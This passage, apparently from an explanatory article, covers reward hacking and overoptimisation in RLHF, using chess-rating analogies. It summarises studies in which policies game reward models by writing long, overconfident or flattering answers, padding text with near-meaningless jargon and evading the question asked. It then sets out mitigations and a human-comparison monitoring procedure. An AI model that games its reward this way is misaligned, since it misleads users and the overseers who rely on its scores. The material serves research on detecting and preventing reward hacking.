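The penalty shortened the answers, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Leaving out expressions of doubt reduces the length penalty, and it can also raise the score because reward models tend to favour confident answers. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have judged the correction a success.

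Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can always tell whether a correction has removed a bias or shifted it, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set. The outcome depends on the responses the policy learns to write, which the fixed set does not contain. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and flattery in the trained policy's own responses.

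Some exploits are obvious to a reader. In Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, and the policy strung together technical and celestial words into almost meaningless text. When another user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compares with one to Las Vegas, the policy praised the beaches at length and never compared the prices.

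### Fresh comparisons over four rounds

A chess federation keeps up with a changing player by rating new games. The nearest equivalent for a policy is iterated RLHF, in which annotators compare the latest policy's responses and the developer retrains the reward model on those comparisons, then trains the policy again. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a total distance d into k rounds would add β × d × ln k to the gold score. In the example above, four rounds over the same distance would raise the gain from 1.8 to 4.3. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round, and expected the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds.

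In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to simulate the annotator. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the simulated judgements had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered each of 1,000 instructions twice, the simulated annotator chose between the two answers, and a new reward model learned from the choices. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps, and the researchers tested it every 300 steps on 2,000 unseen instructions. They repeated nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds, and one with four.

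They varied which comparisons the reward model learned from, how they combined the reward models from different rounds, and which policy they started from.

Pooling the comparisons from every round gave the best results, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest round, or a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds, was worse. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the other two. Its advantage probably comes more from the amount of data than from the variety of policies, since the sample also had that variety and did only slightly better than the latest round alone.

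Combining reward models helped less. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or their weights was about as good as using only the latest model. With the larger models, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to pooling.

The safest method was to start every round from the original policy and train it against the improved reward model. When a round started from the previous round's policy, damage carried over. Policies trained this way overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of the two policies gave steady improvement but could not repair the worst-damaged runs.

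Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, first-round policies fell below their starting quality, but fourth-round policies stayed above it when each round restarted from the original policy. Gains were small after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimisation in the fourth. The gap between the reward model's scores and the annotator's still widened as the policy moved far from its start.

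The models were tiny by current standards, and simulated annotators don't have the fatigue or changes of mind that affect people's judgements, but results with real annotators point the same way. *Safe RLHF* (2023) collected new preferences in three rounds, and people rated the final model 364 Elo points above the original for helpfulness. The share of harmful responses fell from 53% to 2.5%. Both changes reflect additional training as well as the new preferences.

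A developer might update the reward model from the policy itself to save on annotators. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* does this by giving the reward model the policy's internal states, which differ visibly when the policy is overoptimising. This can help the reward model detect a change in the policy, but the developer still needs new human judgements to find out whether people like the change.

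### Capping large reward gaps

FIDE's 400-point rule limits the rating difference that enters its formula. The method of Fu and colleagues, Preference as Reward, limits the reward in a similar way. The policy's response plays a game against a reference response from the starting policy, and the reward is its expected score:

training reward = σ(r(response) − r(reference))

Raising the reward gap from 0 to 1 increases the training reward from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising the gap from 4 to 5 increases the training reward only from 0.982 to 0.993. Once a response has a large predicted lead, the policy gains almost nothing by exaggerating the features that produced that lead.

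The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model against several versions of the reward, and a judge model compared the results with the starting policy:

| Reward used in training | Win rate, corrected for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped around its running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Separate quality score, trained to ignore length | 0.0% | 3,672 |
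| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping scores around a running average failed, probably because the average rose with the policy's scores, raising the cap too. A fixed cap, which the reference response provides, worked better. Training against the quality score that was supposed to ignore length produced the longest answers.

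When training continued for a second pass through the data, Preference as Reward kept its win rate while the next two methods declined. Its main benefit was to give the developer more time to stop training before quality fell, and it did not make the best version of the policy much better. The effect varied on other models. Under GRPO, a Llama model's win rate fell from 68% to 52% with the raw score and ended near 62% with the cap, while a Qwen model did slightly better without the cap.

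GRPO weakens any cap because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. In a group of two responses, capped rewards of 0.982 and 0.993 end up as far apart as rewards of 0.50 and 0.73 would. A cap also leaves the order of responses unchanged. In the example with apologies, the apology still earns the highest reward. It gets 0.88 and a good answer gets 0.73 if the reference scores 0.

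### Outliers, cautious scores and old results

Elo-MMR limits how far one freak contest can move a player's rating. Similarly, PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction, usually 20%. This limit steadies training but doesn't prevent overoptimisation. The policy that ended with a win rate of 0.1% was trained with it throughout. Unlike a chess player, who can't repeat a freak result at will, a policy can produce an overrated response in every batch, so many small updates add up to a large one.

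Ensembles of reward models are a partial counterpart in RLHF to cautious scoring. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, they worked well only with the larger reward models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared two ensemble methods. The one that always used the lowest score kept answers shorter, while the other produced answers close to the maximum length, as ordinary PPO did.

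Elo and Glicko let old games lose influence because players change. That reason does not apply to reward models, because a saved response stays the same. In a test with a simulated annotator, pooling the comparisons from every round worked better than keeping only the newest. A developer does have a reason to drop old comparisons if the annotators or their instructions have changed, but a test with a simulated annotator could not show this.

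### The distance penalty

Most RLHF uses a KL divergence penalty to lower the reward for unfamiliar responses, because the reward model has the least evidence about them. This is similar to deducting points from a player for adopting a new style, which no federation does.

The penalty applies to harmful and useful changes alike. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had an effect like stopping training early. The gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. A small divergence does not guarantee safety. In the apology example, a quarter of the responses contain an apology at a KL divergence of only 0.9.

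Recent experiments give different results on how strong the penalty should be. Fu and colleagues raised its weight from 0.01 to 0.1 and got a lower reward but a higher win rate. Raychev and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.1 to 0.002, and the policy's peak rating under the reference judge rose from 357 to 1122. The two policies were probably at different points on the curve. Raychev and colleagues' policies had moved very little, with recorded KL divergences below 1, so they still had room to improve. A developer therefore can't copy a penalty weight from another project and has to find the peak by measurement.

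### Monitoring with fresh comparisons

If the reward keeps rising while people stop preferring the new responses, that is a warning sign of error in the reward model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) checked for this by calculating two Elo ratings for each saved version of a policy, one from crowdworkers' choices and one from the reward model's scores. A growing difference between the two ratings exposed the error.

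Here is an invented example, with 400 new human comparisons against the starting policy at each checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | Win rate predicted by the reward model | Win rate among annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 59% |
| 2 | 70% | 66% |
| 3 | 80% | 68% |
| 4 | 88% | 65% |

The drop from 68% to 65% could be chance, since the difference has a standard error of 3.3 points. But the reward model predicted a rise of 8 points, so the result is 11 points below the prediction, a gap of more than three standard errors. Comparing the two columns therefore gives a warning before the decline is certain. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, predictions roughly matched the judge's win rates up to about 80% and became unreliable above that.

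A monitoring procedure could work as follows:

1. Before training, set aside several hundred prompts of every kind the policy will face, and save the starting policy's responses to them. Keep both out of the training data.
2. At regular checkpoints, have the current policy answer the same prompts. Ask annotators to compare each answer with the saved one, in random order and without knowing which is which.
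3. Compute σ(reward gap) for every pair and average the results. Averaging the gaps first would give a different and usually more extreme prediction. Compare this average with the annotators' win rate, overall and for each kind of prompt.
4. Measure length, stated confidence, flattery and repetition in the new answers. The reference judge of Raychev and colleagues gave a high rating to one policy even though 94% of its stories opened with the same line.
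5. Include questions with checkable answers. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing, in which case the annotators' win rate would rise along with the reward.
6. Decide in advance when to stop, for example when the annotators' win rate has not risen for two checkpoints while the predicted rate has. Go back to the checkpoint with the highest win rate and confirm it with new comparisons, because the best of several measurements is usually too high.
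7. To continue, collect comparisons on the latest responses to other prompts, add them to all the earlier ones and retrain the reward model. Link its scale to the old one with an anchor set, then restart from the original policy.

Four hundred comparisons per checkpoint is a small number compared with the tens of thousands in a typical preference dataset. A developer who can't collect that many at every checkpoint can use a judge model for the checkpoints in between. In a check by Fu and colleagues, two of the researchers judged 200 pairs and agreed with the judge model on about 75% of them and with each other on 78%. Their win rates for the policy were 70% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. But the judge should come from a different model family than the reward model, and people should still make the comparisons that decide when to stop training, because two models can share the error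 that the policy has learned to exploit.
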